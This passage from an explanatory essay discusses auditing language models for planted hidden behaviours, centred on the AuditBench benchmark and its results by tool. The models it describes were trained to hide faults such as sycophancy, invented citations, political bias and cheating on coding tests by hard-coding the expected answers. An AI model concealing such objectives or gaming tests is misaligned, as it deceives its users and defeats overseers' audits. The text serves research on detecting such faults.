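With language models, researchers ask examiners to name the fault, which tests their understanding of the model more directly than asking for a rating. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and other teams try to identify it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the model's hidden objective was to get high scores in training rather than do what its users wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective with the help of auditing tools. This shows that people can find an unknown fault in a language model, but four teams are too few to tell which tools helped. The same teams also can't repeat the game, because they now know the answer.

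AuditBench replaces the teams with an agent that runs on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent examines 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained all of them not to reveal the behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method.

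The agent can always chat with the model and set the model's instructions. In most conditions it also gets one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, the agent makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model decides whether any guess matches it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
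| Raw text completion, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools give the agent a wide variety of the model's outputs without looking inside the model. This makes the agent more likely to see an input that triggers the behaviour. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. When it had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained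 on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Plain chat rarely revealed this behaviour, and none of the interpretability tools helped.

Interpretability tools helped with some models. Five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confessions. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. However, the researchers had also used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, and two helper-based tools each succeeded in 15 runs.

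The interpretability tools made almost no difference with models trained on conversations using the weaker method. With the stronger method, they reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

### From a clue to the right conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder returned features about programming contests for this model, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, which the agent mistook for excessive agreement with the user. The data scientist who accepted the spike at age 38 also saw the evidence but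 missed what it meant.

Misleading evidence can also keep an examiner from finding what it would otherwise find. Models whose activations had been changed to make them more honest often said they had faults that they didn't, and the agent followed these false leads. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using plain chat. But the summaries helped it recognise a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, which it did in 41 runs instead of 17.

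These failures are partly due to the agent. It never used the text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and a more capable agent or a human expert might do better. But the scoring is generous, since an agent gets full credit for one right guess even if it also makes nine wrong ones. The agent also starts with the information that there is something to find. Because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

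### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its activations that is fairly easy to interpret, while a fault that develops during ordinary training could be more spread out. Planted faults can also be harder to find, for instance when researchers train the model to hide them.

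The success rate depends heavily on how researchers plant the faults. Averaged across tools, it ranged in AuditBench from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise argues that the way researchers train such models strongly affects how well interpretability tools work on them. A tool that does well on one set of planted faults may therefore fail on another, and *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results on planted faults might not transfer to real ones.

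An examiner who misses a planted behaviour has not necessarily misunderstood the model, because the model may rarely show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Sheshadri and colleagues had confirmed that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the original model did, but this is a less demanding standard.

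People can also find the planted fault without examining the rest of the model. A data scientist could notice the spike at 38 and still miss the three names for federal employees. The AuditBench researchers did not remove the faults that Llama already had, so an agent could get no credit for reporting a real problem, or get full credit while missing several others.

*Pando* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. Its researchers train a language model to follow a decision tree, and the examiner has to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) applies the same procedure to models that make decisions about buying cars. One language model sees ten decisions and the output of an interpretability tool, then writes down a rule. Another applies this rule to 90 new cases. Simple baselines show how well an examiner could predict the model's decisions from the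 ten examples alone, so a tool has to improve on that result.

A vague suspicion gets little credit here, because the rule has to work whether or not the fault shows in a given case. *Pando* reports negative results for current interpretability methods and argues that methods that struggle with small, known decision trees are unlikely to succeed in real audits. The test is still narrow, since an examiner who recovers the whole car-buying rule learns nothing about how the same language model answers a medical question.
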